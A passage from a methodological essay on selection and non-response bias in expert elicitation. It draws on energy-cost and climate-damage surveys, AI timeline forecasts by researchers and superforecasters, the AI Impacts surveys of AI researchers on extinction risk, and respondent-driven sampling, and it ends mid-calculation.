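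Sector and region explain only part of the disagreement, and experts who share both can still disagree a great deal. The regression explains about 5% of the variation in the answers when research funding is the only variable, 23% when sector, region and reactor type are added, and 62% when a separate indicator for every expert is also added.

The mix of experts also affected the estimated relationship between research funding and expected cost. Before the researchers controlled for who was answering and which reactor they had in mind, a 1% increase in funding was associated with a 0.068% fall in expected cost. With the controls, the fall was 0.084%, about a quarter larger.

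The results are less certain than the study's very small p-values suggest. The equation treats the errors in the 393 answers as independent, but the answers come from 67 people, and someone who expects one type of reactor to be expensive probably expects the same of others. In addition, one team recruited all the Europeans and the other two recruited the Americans. The two online studies were similar in design, which makes them easier to compare, but a difference in how the teams found their experts would still look like a difference between continents.

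The researchers suggest that industry experts think more about the cost of labour, materials and licences, and that Europeans had seen recent projects run over budget. If so, the higher estimates come from better knowledge. But selection could produce the same pattern, because an academic who thinks nuclear power is too expensive to succeed has less reason to study it. The regression can't distinguish between these explanations, and no one can yet compare the estimates with actual costs in 2030.

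Discussion can partly test whether two groups disagree because one knows something the other doesn't. If so, the gap should shrink once they share it. Seventeen of the online participants met to explain their answers to one another, and only a few made even marginal changes afterwards. This is weak evidence against a simple lack of information, although years of experience on building sites may be hard to pass on in a meeting.

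### Solar power and three other technologies

The gaps between sectors did not reappear for solar power. In *The effects of expert selection, elicitation design, and R&D assumptions*, Verdolini, Anadon and colleagues gathered five studies from 2007 to 2011 with 65 experts, 39 of whom were included in the main regressions. The studies had asked about different quantities, including the price of solar panels, their efficiency and the cost of the electricity, so the researchers converted all the answers to the cost of a unit of electricity in 2030. They also accounted for several answers coming from the same person, which makes their tests more cautious than those in the nuclear study.

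Neither sector nor region had a statistically significant effect on the middle estimates. Verdolini and colleagues suggest that people learned different lessons from working in the two industries, because those in nuclear power during those years saw delays and rising costs, while those in solar power saw prices fall quickly. That is plausible, but they go too far in saying that expert selection had no effect. There were 39 experts, and all the Europeans came from one of the five studies, which asked its question in a different form, so a moderate difference could easily have gone undetected.

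The interview method mattered much more. Experts who answered in person gave middle estimates around 60% lower than those who answered online. The nuclear study found no clear effect of interview method, but only 3% of its estimates were given in person.

The solar experts who were interviewed were more optimistic than those who filled in online forms, but the interviews may not be the reason, because nobody assigned experts to a method at random. Three studies used interviews and two used online forms, so any other difference between the two groups of studies could have caused the gap. For example, journals had published the three interview studies, while the two online studies had appeared only as reports. Experts who agree to an interview may also differ from those who will only fill in a form. Verdolini and colleagues call for randomised trials to settle such questions and describe their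 results as a guide to future research.

Nemet, Anadon and Verdolini (2016), in *Quantifying the effects of expert selection and elicitation design on experts' confidence*, extended the comparison to biofuels, electricity from biomass, and coal plants that capture their carbon dioxide. They compared best-case costs, defined as the cost each expert gave only a 10% chance of beating. Academics had lower best-case costs than industry experts for nuclear power and carbon capture, but higher ones for biofuels. Europeans had higher best-case costs than Americans for both kinds of bioenergy, with no significant difference for nuclear or solar power. A forecaster therefore can't apply one technology's correction for academic optimism to another.

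The mix of experts also changes how uncertain a panel appears. Nemet and colleagues divided the gap between each expert's high and low values by the middle value. On average across the five technologies, this range was 12% wider for academics than for industry experts, and 12% narrower for Europeans than for Americans. It was 33% wider in interviews than in online or postal surveys. The researchers credit skilled interviewers with getting people to consider extremes, but add that people who agree to an interview may already have had a wider range of outcomes in mind.

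### Economists and natural scientists on climate damage

Estimates differ more between groups of experts from different disciplines. For *Expert opinion on climate change*, Nordhaus (1994) interviewed 19 experts, including economists, other social scientists and natural scientists, about the economic harm from global warming. In *Climate Change Policy*, Roughgarden and Schneider (1999) reprint the answers of the 18 who completed the questions on total damage. The table gives the average of their middle estimates as a percentage of world output.

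| Group | Loss from 3°C of warming by 2090 | Loss from 6°C of warming by 2090 |
|---|---|---|
| Natural scientists | 13.0% | 38.5% |
| Environmental economists | 6.6% | 13.3% |
| Other social scientists, mostly mainstream economists | 1.5% | 3.9% |
| All 18 respondents | 3.6% | 10.4% |

On these averages, natural scientists expected about nine times as much damage from 3°C of warming as mainstream economists did. But the comparison rests on very few people. The natural scientists' averages match those of just two respondents, who answered 5% and 21%. The environmental economists' averages match those of three, who answered 1.5%, 1.9% and 16.3%. Without the 16.3% answer, the environmental economists would average 1.7%, almost the same as the mainstream group.

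The evidence for the direction of the gap is stronger than the evidence for its size. The two experts who appear to be natural scientists gave the highest and third-highest of the 18 answers. If discipline were unrelated to the answers, both would be in the top three about one time in fifty.

The balance of disciplines strongly affected the survey's result. Weighting the three groups equally would raise the average loss from 3.6% to 7.0%. The median of the 18 answers, which the two very high ones barely affect, is about 1.9%.

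These choices affect policy recommendations. Nordhaus's own climate and economy model, with a loss of 1.33% at 3°C, gave a recommended tax of about $5 per ton of carbon in 1995. When Roughgarden and Schneider ran the model many times with damages drawn from the survey's answers, the median recommended tax was about $23.

The economist Steve Keen objects in *The appallingly bad neoclassical economics of climate change* (2020) that surveys of this kind diluted scientists' extreme warnings with economists' optimistic expectations. He is right that the average hides the disagreement. But diluting the warnings is a mistake only if the scientists are closer to the truth, and answering the question requires knowledge that neither group fully had. Climate scientists may know more about what 6°C of warming would do to rainfall, while economists may know more about how farms and trade would adapt.

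Some of the gap may also come from what people counted as damage. Excluding the two lowest and two highest answers, respondents who expected heavy losses also tended to place more of those losses outside the standard national accounts, which record goods and services with a market price. Two people could agree about how many species will disappear and still give different totals because they value species differently. Changing the mix of disciplines on the panel would then change both the values and the predictions that the estimate reflects. Roughgarden and Schneider cite Morgan, among others, for the view that analysts should present such groups separately, but they mostly combined them because the groups were so small.

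### Do optimists become AI researchers?

In these examples, researchers found a gap and then looked for a cause. *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, by AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, instead starts from a cause. It argues that forecasts depend partly on knowledge and partly on temperament and other things unrelated to expertise. People who expect AI to advance quickly have more reason to enter the field, and those who expect human-level AI soon have more reason to specialise in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of intellectual work people do. AI researchers should therefore predict earlier dates than randomly chosen people would if they learned as much about the subject, and AGI researchers should predict earlier dates still.

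The argument applies only to forecasts that rest on personal judgment. A calculation that others can check depends less on the forecasters' temperament, though the same people may supply its inputs. AI Impacts thinks most AI predictions depend heavily on judgment.

AI Impacts used the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) dataset, a collection of public predictions. The median date that AGI researchers gave for human-level AI was about two decades earlier than the median date given by other AI researchers. People outside the field gave even later dates, although AI Impacts considers this less clear. The predictions since 2000 come from 13 AGI researchers, 16 other AI researchers, 6 futurists and 6 others.

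Chance can greatly affect comparisons between groups this small. If the dates within each group had a standard deviation of 25 years, a 95% interval for the difference between the averages of groups of 13 and 16 people would extend about 18 years on either side. A gap of 20 years would then be compatible with a true gap of 2 to 38 years. Public statements are also a selected sample of what researchers think, since someone with a striking prediction is more likely to publish it than someone with no idea is to say so.

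AGI researchers would bias a combined forecast only if they were overrepresented in it, and AI Impacts finds that they are. Of the surveys it had recorded, 80% targeted AI or AGI researchers, and around half of those targeted AGI researchers. The resulting error can be much smaller than the gap between AGI researchers' predictions and those of the rest of the field. For example, if AGI researchers make up 10% of the field but 45% of the statements (their share of the 29 from AI and AGI researchers), and their dates are on average 20 years earlier than everyone else's, the combined average is (0.45 − 0.10) × 20 = 7 years too early as a measure of the field's opinion.

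AI Impacts instead tries to estimate when human-level AI will actually arrive, so it also accounts for the optimism of AI researchers as a whole. It concludes that predictions are probably too early by on the order of decades.

### How much a gap can show

AI Impacts accepts that expertise is hard to rule out as the reason for the difference, since AGI researchers may know more about AGI. Wishful thinking, or a habit of underestimating how long projects take, could also contribute without any selection. Because several causes could push AGI researchers towards early dates and few obvious ones push the other way, AI Impacts treats the difference as a rough upper limit on the selection bias.

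The limit fails if knowledge and selection shift forecasts in opposite directions. Suppose AGI research attracts optimists whose forecasts are 30 years earlier than other researchers', and working on the problem then teaches them enough about its difficulty to add 10 years. The observed gap would be 20 years, but the selection effect would be 30. AI Impacts acknowledges that expertise could shift forecasts in either direction, so its limit is best read as a guess about which causes are likely.

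Comparing two groups from the same field also misses any bias they share. If optimism draws people into AI generally, AGI researchers and other AI researchers will both give early dates, and the shared bias will cancel when one group's dates are subtracted from the other's. A comparison with people outside the field would reveal that bias, but outsiders are a selected group too. People who expect little from AI are more likely to stay out of it, so outsiders' dates will be too late.

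AI Impacts argues that most of the gap between the two groups' forecasts comes from the specialists' distance from the field's average, because they are the smaller group. If AGI researchers are 10% of all AI researchers and their average forecast is 20 years earlier than everyone else's, it is 18 years earlier than the average for the whole field, while the other 90% are only 2 years later than that average. This reasoning works when the comparison group is nearly everyone else in the field, but not when it is also small and unusual.

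### Experts against superforecasters

Superforecasters are generalists with a record of high accuracy on questions that have resolved. They offer a useful check on AI experts because they didn't choose AI as a career. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave superforecasters and experts on threats to humanity 59 questions, many of them about those threats. The superforecasters thought AI was much less dangerous than the AI experts did.

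One explanation for the gap between AI safety researchers and generalist forecasters is that people become AI safety researchers only if they already think the danger is serious. Their move also changes the group they leave. Suppose 20 of 100 generalist forecasters think AI is very dangerous, and 10 of those 20 move into AI safety. Of the 90 who remain, 10 hold that view, so its share has fallen from 20% to 11%. The gap between the groups then overstates how far the experts are from a neutral position.

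Incentives are a weaker explanation. Critics pointed out that safety researchers' jobs and standing depend on the risk being high. But companies that build AI gain if people think the risk is low, so the same reasoning can account for a bias in either direction. The argument from incentives also doesn't settle which kind of expertise is needed. An AI researcher knows more about what the systems may be able to do, while a good geopolitical forecaster may know more about how conflicts unfold and how governments respond to threats.

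The tournament's organizers also tried to resolve the disagreement through discussion, as the nuclear researchers had done on a smaller scale. Participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but large differences remained. One superforecaster who took part later wrote that the discussion became far less useful after a couple of weeks, partly because it was spread over so many questions. He also thought that many of his colleagues had dismissed recent progress in AI as another round of hype without looking at it closely. Participants may therefore not have absorbed the other side's evidence, so their failure to converge doesn't show that selection caused the gap.

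Some of the tournament's shorter-term questions are a better test because their outcomes can be checked. The superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of the most expensive AI training run by 2024 was $35 million, and the experts' was $65 million. By one rough estimate, OpenAI had already spent about $60 million on GPT-4, which it released in 2023. On that question, the experts' higher forecast reflected better judgment, regardless of why they had entered the field.

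However, early results of this kind favour people who expect fast progress. A forecast that costs will stay below a certain level can be proved wrong at any time, while a forecast that they will reach a higher level can't be proved wrong until the deadline. Scoring the two groups halfway through will therefore show more failures among the cautious forecasts.

By 2026, experts and superforecasters were much closer on how fast AI would develop. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives answers from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, whose members include AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters. The institute surveyed the panel and members of the public between 20 April and 11 May.

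The panel defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, and costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The median expert and the median superforecaster both saw an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047.

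The condition makes the dates sound earlier than they are. Multiplying 80% by 50% puts the experts' unconditional chance of AGI by 2050 at only about 40%. Their conditional forecast reaches 75% in 2065, so their unconditional chance passes 50% in the late 2050s. These estimates are approximate because they combine the medians of separate questions. The question is also about when most panelists will agree that AGI exists, so the answer depends on who is on the panel as well as on what AI can do. A panel with more sceptics would probably recognise AGI later.

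The panel's superforecasters have also moved closer to its experts. In mid-2025 and again in 2026, members rated how much AI will affect society by 2040, on a scale where 7 is the technology of a decade and 8 the technology of a century. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which cut the gap from 0.36 to 0.17. Because these are the same people, a change in membership can't explain the shift, whereas it could in Anthropic's staff surveys.

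The generalist superforecasters moved towards the experts' views, which suggests that the experts had recognised something earlier. If the two groups had differed only in their optimism about AI, the generalists would have had no obvious reason to move. However, the movement is small, and the generalists may also have deferred to expert opinion.

The panel's forecasts about METR's time horizons support the same conclusion. A time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that an AI system can complete at a given success rate. The panel forecast when a system would reach a horizon of at least eight hours at an 80% success rate, and how long the horizon at that rate would be by the end of 2026.

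| Group | Median year for eight-hour tasks | Median horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2028 | 3.5 hours |
| Experts | 2030 | 3.4 hours |
| Public | 2037 | 3 hours |

Experts gave earlier dates than the public, as AI Impacts' argument predicts. But if career choice were the whole explanation, superforecasters should resemble the public, and they gave the earliest date of all. Knowledge better explains the gap between superforecasters and the public, unless the superforecasters who joined a long-running panel on AI were unusually enthusiastic about AI.

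The longest horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added Mythos Preview to its results, with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. This was above the public's median forecast for the end of 2026 and 18 minutes below the experts' median, with more than seven months left in the year. The experts will have underestimated progress on this measure unless it almost stops for the rest of 2026.

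This is one benchmark over a short period, and experts could underestimate progress on software tasks and still predict AGI too early, since AGI requires far more. But a forecaster who had followed AI Impacts' reasoning and moved the experts' dates later to correct for optimism would have made this forecast worse.

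## Testing for non-response in surveys of AI researchers

Comparisons between groups of experts use only the answers of people who took part. A researcher who invites everyone on a list can also study those who did not respond, because the list has their names. AI Impacts has tried this with its Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace led in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024.

In 2023 the median respondent put the chance that AI will cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 5%. Some critics suspect that worried researchers were more eager to answer. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, raises a different possibility, that such surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. Both could be right, since a person can expect rapid progress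 and also fear it.

### How the 2023 survey worked

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at one of five leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. They found email addresses for 20,066 of them, and 18,459 of the addresses worked. Of the people they reached, 2,778 (15%) answered at least one question.

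AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) offered payment to attract people whose reasons for answering had nothing to do with their opinions. The team first tested whether payment helped by offering $50 to 1,003 people chosen at random and nothing to another 1,003. The group offered payment responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team offered $50 to everyone. It also announced the survey in advance and sent at least four reminders. The invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk.

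Inviting everyone on the list prevents researchers from choosing between candidates, but the list can still be unrepresentative. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, objects in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the six venues include none of the main conferences on AI ethics. This omission is selection bias if the result is taken to represent everyone who does research on AI, but not if the survey is meant to represent people who publish at leading technical venues.

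### People who left partway through

The survey team randomly gave each person one of three versions of the extinction question, so each version has only 655 to 1,321 answers. Some readers mistakenly concluded from these counts that most people had skipped the question. On average, people answered 96% of the ordinary questions they saw, and 95% of those who began the survey finished it.

In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace calculates the most that drop-out could have changed the median. If the 5% who left were the least worried, the true median would be at about the 47.5th percentile of the recorded answers. For the later extinction question, which up to 5% of the remaining people might have skipped, it would be at about the 45th. The answer at both percentiles is still 5%.

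This check is convincing because so few respondents dropped out. In the 2022 survey only 73% finished, so the same worst case would have put the true median near the 32nd percentile of the answers received.

It is harder to draw conclusions about people who never began the survey. Grace argues that if the subject put many people off, more respondents would have quit on reaching the questions about extinction. That is reasonable, but someone halfway through a 16-minute survey that pays $50 on completion has more reason to continue than someone who has just opened the invitation email.

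Another 492 people opened the survey and left without answering anything. They could see at most three pages of questions, and only the third mentioned extinction, so Grace expects that many left before reaching it. But at least one invited researcher declined because of the content. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American that he read the questions and found that many took an "AI-doomer" perspective.

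The 492 are enough to matter in an extreme case. Everyone also received a question about the long-run effects of AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Of the 2,704 who answered it, 57.8% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction. If all 492 had answered with less than 5%, the share would fall to 48.9% and the median would fall below 5%. The median would not change if even one in ten of them had given 5% or more.

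### What the invitation gave away

A vague invitation can't stop people from deciding whether to respond based on a survey's subject if they already know the subject. The emails named some of the researchers and their institutions and linked to earlier surveys, which had received a lot of press coverage. Dietterich's complaint began "As in previous years", so he knew what to expect.

Distrust of the organisers could also keep researchers from responding. Open Philanthropy, where Carlsmith worked on his brain estimate, helped fund the 2023 survey, and some researchers suspect that funders worried about extinction influenced the questions. AI Impacts replies that money for such work has been easy to find, so the team had little reason to please anyone. That answers the concern about slanted questions, but researchers who suspected a slant may still have ignored the invitation.

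In 2022, Grace tried different logos and affiliations in the survey invitations, including those of Oxford University, AI Impacts and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for its concern about AI risk. Before reminders, every combination got a response rate of 8 or 9%. She warns that this was not a careful experiment, because she was changing other parts of the invitation at the same time.

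Response rates can also stay equal while the mix of respondents changes. Suppose 9% of both worried researchers and the rest respond to a plain invitation. Adding a logo that reassures the first group and annoys the second might change those rates to 11% and 7%. If the two groups are the same size, the overall rate is still 9%, but worried researchers now make up 61% of the sample instead of half. Comparing people's answers under each logo would be a better test than comparing response rates.

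The 2016 survey provides better evidence that the organisers' reputation did not produce the result. Hardly anyone had heard of AI Impacts then, the response rate was somewhat higher, and the median for extremely bad outcomes was also 5%.

The vague invitation probably brought in some people who would otherwise have refused. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it because he thought the survey encouraged baseless speculation about extinction. His answers are in the data, but he now knows what the survey is about and may well ignore the next invitation. Each round therefore makes it harder to keep the survey's subject from influencing who takes part.

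### Comparing respondents with non-respondents

Grace and colleagues looked up public information on the gender, region, seniority and workplace of random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. Some groups were clearly less likely to respond. The table combines their figures with those in the AI Impacts FAQ.

| Group | Participation | How the group's answers differed |
|---|---|---|
| People working in industry | 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents | Median extinction risk still at least 5% |
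| Women | 66% as common among respondents as among non-respondents | Fewer extreme outcomes, good or bad |
| People with at least 1,000 citations | 69% as likely to respond as the average invitee | Little difference on extremely bad outcomes |
| People with undergraduate degrees from Asia | 84% as likely to respond as the average invitee | Human-level AI 11 years earlier, and a higher median extinction risk |

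Only about one in ten people on the list was a woman, so with samples of this size the 95% interval for the 66% runs from roughly 40% to 100%. The FAQ describes the 66% slightly differently, as women's response rate relative to everyone's, which would make the gap a little larger.

The effect on the results seems to be modest. People with undergraduate degrees from Asia gave 39% of the forecasts for human-level AI, but their lower response rate implies that they made up about 46% of the list. Given the 11-year gap between the groups' forecasts, weighting this group at 46% would make the average date about 0.8 years earlier. It would also raise the estimate of extinction risk, so this imbalance made the survey's results less alarming.

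Changing how people express a forecast matters far more. When Grace and colleagues asked for the year in which human-level AI would have a 50% chance of existing, the combined answer was 17 years away. When they named years and asked for probabilities, the combined forecast reached 50% at 34 years. Reweighting the sample by region doesn't correct this kind of difference.

Mitchell ignored her invitation because she doesn't usually answer strangers who ask her to do more work, and she suspected that junior people would be overrepresented among respondents. The citation figures support her suspicion, but seniority, at least as measured by citations, made little difference to the answers. Among respondents with over 1,000 citations, 59.0% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes, compared with 57.8% of all respondents.

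Time in the field had a larger effect. Only 48.0% of respondents who had spent 20 years or more in their current field gave at least 5%, so a survey of them alone would have had a median below 5%. However, the share was 54.7% among respondents who had started their doctorates by 2003, a group of similar age, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

None of these comparisons shows whether opinions affected who responded among people with the same background. Suppose 18% of worried academics and 12% of unworried ones respond, and the same rates hold in industry, among women, and in every region. The respondents would match the list on every characteristic the team looked up, but worried people would still be overrepresented. The Census Bureau's vaccination survey had the same problem.

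### People who had thought little about the subject

The team also asked respondents how much they had already thought about the social impacts of machines smarter than humans. Only 10.3% chose "a great deal", the option for people with a particular interest in the subject. Grace agrees that people from the AI safety community were probably more likely to take part, and she uses this figure as a rough upper limit on their share of respondents.

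That limit makes it hard to attribute the median to committed safety researchers. Even if everyone in the 10.3% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, so did 53% of the other respondents, so the median without the 10.3% would still be at least 5%.

Grace then looked only at people who had thought about the subject "a little" or "very little", meaning it had come up in conversation a few times at most. Their median for extinction or a similar loss of power was also 5%. She argues that someone who has barely considered a subject is unlikely to spend a quarter of an hour on a survey because of it. Such people are also less likely to have recognised the survey or its organisers.

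The test is a good check on whether activists produced the result, but it can't show that taking part was unrelated to opinion. Among researchers who have thought little about AI risk, those who feel vaguely uneasy may find a survey on the future of AI worthwhile, while those who consider the topic science fiction may delete the email. If 1,000 such researchers are evenly divided, and 18% of the uneasy ones and 12% of the dismissive ones respond, the survey receives 90 uneasy answers and 60 dismissive ones. Uneasy people then make up 60% of the low-interest respondents instead of 50%.

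Leaving out the most interested respondents also doesn't add the most sceptical non-respondents to the data. Dietterich had thought about the subject and declined for that reason, and people like him will be missing whichever respondents Grace removes.

The median can also miss differences between groups because people tend to give probabilities as round numbers. The recorded answer is 5% at both the 45th and 50th percentiles, so two groups can have the same median and differ noticeably in how many people give low answers. Grace and colleagues found such a difference, with people who had thought more about AI risks giving higher probabilities to extremely bad outcomes. If those people were also more willing to take part, the average is somewhat too high even though the median did not change.

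### How strong the selection would have to be

Other critics object to the response rate itself, noting that some medical journals expect at least 60%. Grace and colleagues reply that 15% is within the normal range for a large expert survey. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26%, with about 10% expected for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. This shows that the team recruited competently, but their survey could still be as biased as others with similar response rates.

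Without assumptions about the people who didn't answer, the share of researchers on the list who give extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance could be anywhere from 8% to 94%. Narrowing this range takes outside information. A more useful question is how much higher the response rate would have to be among worried researchers than among others to change the conclusion. The table starts from the 2023 answers about extremely bad outcomes. In each column, "worried" means giving at least the probability shown.

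| Worried people's chance of responding, relative to others | True share giving at least 5% | True share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 58% | 38% |
| 1.2 times | 53% | 34% |
| 1.37 times | 50% | 31% |
| 1.5 times | 48% | 29% |
| 2 times | 41% | 23% |
| 3 times | 31% | 17% |

If worried researchers were 1.37 times as likely to respond as the others (for example, 17.3% against 12.7%), the corrected share who see at least a 5% chance of disaster would fall to half. The checks don't rule out a difference that small, and the differences between men and women and between academia and industry were larger. So the claim that most AI researchers see at least a 5% chance of disaster is fairly fragile.

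A ratio of two or three is much less likely. The invitation mentioned only progress in AI, and most respondents said they had given the social impacts of very advanced AI no special attention, so there is no obvious reason why worried people would have been so much more eager to respond. Even with a threefold difference, about one researcher in six would see at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. The survey is therefore good evidence against the idea that only a few eccentrics in the field take the danger seriously, and providing such evidence is one of Grace's main reasons for running it.

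The survey is much weaker evidence about the danger of AI than about what researchers think of it. Dietterich doubts that most respondents analyzed the risk carefully, and Grace agrees that the forecasts are rough and unreliable. Even with a perfect response rate, the survey would only have measured the field's rough guesses more accurately.

### The 2024 survey and a larger rival

The latest results, from answers given in December 2024, appeared in September 2026 in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the team wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at the same six venues in 2023. It received 2,052 responses (10%) and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

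The median answer to the general question about extinction rose from 5% to 10%, but the average rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Across the three versions of the question, the share of respondents giving at least 10% went from about 46% or 47% to 51%. Because so many people choose 5% or 10%, this small increase past 50% was enough to double the median.

A change in who responded could explain that movement. If opinion had not changed, worried people's response rate relative to everyone else's would have needed to rise by only about 20% from its 2023 level. The overall response rate fell by a third between the two surveys, so the mix of respondents could easily have changed that much. Opinion may also have shifted for good reasons, since AI improved a great deal in those 14 months. Separating the two explanations requires answers from the same people in both years.

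In 2024 the team tried one new check, a link through which people who declined to take part could quickly explain why. Only 12 did so, and two of them mentioned the consequences they expected from this sort of research, such as support for slowing AI down or less attention to present problems. Even if the 12 were typical of everyone who declined, that result would be compatible with a true share of anywhere from 2% to 48%. It is doubtful that they were typical, because they volunteered to explain themselves.

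Grace mentions that about 10% of non-respondents may have stayed away because they dismissed the danger, but she bases this figure on a tiny informal poll and thinks it is too high. Even 10% would not have changed the 2023 median. If all the other non-respondents resembled the respondents, 53% of the people on the list would still have given extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

The team also believes that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because these companies publish less and less at the six venues. Comparing respondents with non-respondents can't detect this, since researchers who have stopped publishing there are in neither group. Their absence may matter more for forecasts of progress than for views on risk, because they see new systems first.

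O'Donovan and colleagues (2025) surveyed AI researchers in a study about 53% larger than the 2023 survey, with a response rate of 4%. Grace, who ran a rival survey, considers its methods worse in most respects. She says that it doesn't appear to report any attempt to reduce or measure non-response bias, that readers can't tell how the team chose whom to invite, and that the team apparently excluded 20% of the completed surveys. The last criticism needs some care because her own 2024 survey discarded 23% of its responses, though it gave a reason.

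A survey with a lower response rate is not necessarily more biased. If worried people are 1.37 times as likely to respond as others, they are overrepresented by the same amount at a response rate of 4% as at 15%. But O'Donovan and colleagues' larger sample can't make up for the missing non-response checks.

Portfolio mentions a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, probably the same one, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open question. This needn't conflict with AI Impacts' results, because a researcher can assign a 10% chance to catastrophe and still worry more about disinformation, which 83% of respondents in 2024 considered a substantial or extreme concern.

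### Paying a small random sample more

Researchers could learn about non-respondents by persuading some of them to respond. They could choose a few hundred people at random, pay them much more than $50, and follow up with each of them personally, instead of offering $50 to nearly 20,000 people. AI Impacts similarly suggests paying some respondents far more than $50 and estimating the effect on the results.

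A higher response rate helps because it leaves fewer people unaccounted for:

bias = share who do not respond × (respondents' average − non-respondents' average)

Suppose 58% of respondents and 48% of non-respondents are worried. With a 15% response rate, the survey's estimate is 8.5 points too high. With a 70% response rate and the same gap, it is 3 points too high. The gap might grow as the response rate rises, because the remaining non-respondents may be the most hostile to the survey, but it would have to nearly triple for the error to be as large as at 15%.

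A smaller survey that pays each respondent more need not cost more overall. Paying 2,778 respondents $50 each costs about $139,000. For almost the same money, a researcher could invite 400 people and pay $500 to each of the 280 who answer, if 70% of them do. Random error would rise from about 2 points either way to about 6. That would be worthwhile if the selection bias in the large survey were 8 points but not if it were 1 point, and the researcher can't determine the size of that bias from the large survey alone.

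Money may not be enough to reach a 70% response rate. Grace has said that when she tried offering $100, the response rate, if anything, fell. Well-paid researchers in industry may hardly notice $100, and a personal call from a colleague might do more. The proposal also fails if the surveyor picks people who are easy to persuade, so the surveyor must draw names at random and count everyone who refuses.

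Researchers could test whether reluctant people think differently by randomly varying the payment they offer for answering. If $50 brought in 15% of those invited, 58% of whom were worried, and $500 brought in 45%, 54% of whom were worried, then about 52% of the people who answered only for the larger sum would be worried. If the 55% who still didn't answer resembled that group, about 53% of everyone invited would be worried.

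That last step is still an assumption, though a milder one than assuming that all non-respondents resemble the people who answered for $50. The test also needs a fairly large sample. If 1,000 people were offered $500 and 450 accepted, the payments would total $225,000, and the 54% would have a margin of error of nearly 5 points. An experiment of that size could reveal a large bias, but it could easily miss the four-point difference in this example. In the 2023 pilot, a 15% response rate would yield only about 150 answers from each group of 1,003, so a comparison between the paid and unpaid groups would have a margin of error of about 11 points.

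## Estimates from referral chains

Researchers who find experts through recommendations have no list like the one AI Impacts used for its survey. People who study drug injectors face the same problem, and in 1997 the sociologist Douglas Heckathorn proposed respondent-driven sampling to deal with it. The researcher picks a few people to start from, called *seeds*, and gives each a few numbered coupons to pass on to others in the same population. The people who come forward with a coupon form the first wave and get coupons of their own. According to *Network driven sampling; a critical threshold for design effects* (Rohe, 2015), over 460 studies in 69 countries have used the method.

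Salganik and Heckathorn (2004) argued in *Sampling and Estimation in Hidden Populations Using Respondent-Driven Sampling* that referral samples can support estimates about a whole population, though most statisticians had regarded them as too biased for this. The coupons show who recruited whom, and each participant reports how many people they know in the population. Under certain conditions, this is enough to work out how likely each kind of person was to enter the sample.

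### Where a chain of referrals settles

Take the invented field of 2,000 neuroscientists, half of them modellers and half experimentalists. Suppose that modellers name other modellers 80% of the time, and that experimentalists name their own kind 60% of the time and modellers the other 40%. If m is the share of modellers in one wave, then on average

share in the next wave = 0.8 × m + 0.4 × (1 − m)

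| Wave | Modellers, if all seeds are modellers | Modellers, if all seeds are experimentalists |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 80% | 40% |
| 2 | 72% | 56% |
| 3 | 69% | 62% |
| 4 | 68% | 65% |
| Eventually | 67% | 67% |

The seeds lose their influence quickly here because the distance from two thirds shrinks by 60% with each wave. *Measuring transnational social fields through binational link-tracing sampling* repeats a common claim that about four waves are enough, but that depends on how strong the homophily is. If modellers named modellers 95% of the time and experimentalists named experimentalists 90% of the time, a chain that began with modellers would also settle at two thirds modellers, but its fourth wave would still be 84% modellers.

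The chain in the table settles at two thirds modellers, though they are only half the field, because modellers know more people. If each modeller knows 40 colleagues in the field and each experimentalist knows 20, twice as many people can name a given modeller, so modellers are named twice as often and end up with two thirds of the places. Homophily slows the chain down but doesn't explain the imbalance. If both groups named their own kind 80% of the time, a chain that began with modellers would go from 100% modellers to 80%, 68% and 61%, and would settle at half.

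A real panel also includes the early waves. If two modellers each name two people, and everyone after them does the same, the seeds and three waves total 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 30 interviews. On average, about 22 of the 30 will be modellers. Modellers' answers average 10¹⁵ and experimentalists' 10¹⁷. The panel's average exponent will therefore be about 15.5 instead of 16, making the estimate nearly three times too low.

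### Weighting by the number of colleagues

Volz and Heckathorn (2008), in *Probability Based Estimation Theory for Respondent Driven Sampling*, correct for the extra routes by giving less weight to people who know more colleagues:

estimate = sum of (y/d) ÷ sum of (1/d)

Here y is a person's answer and d is the number of colleagues they know. Suppose a chain that has settled yields 20 modellers and 10 experimentalists. Their plain average is 15.67. To apply the formula, the researcher calculates

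sum of (1/d) = 20/40 + 10/20 = 1

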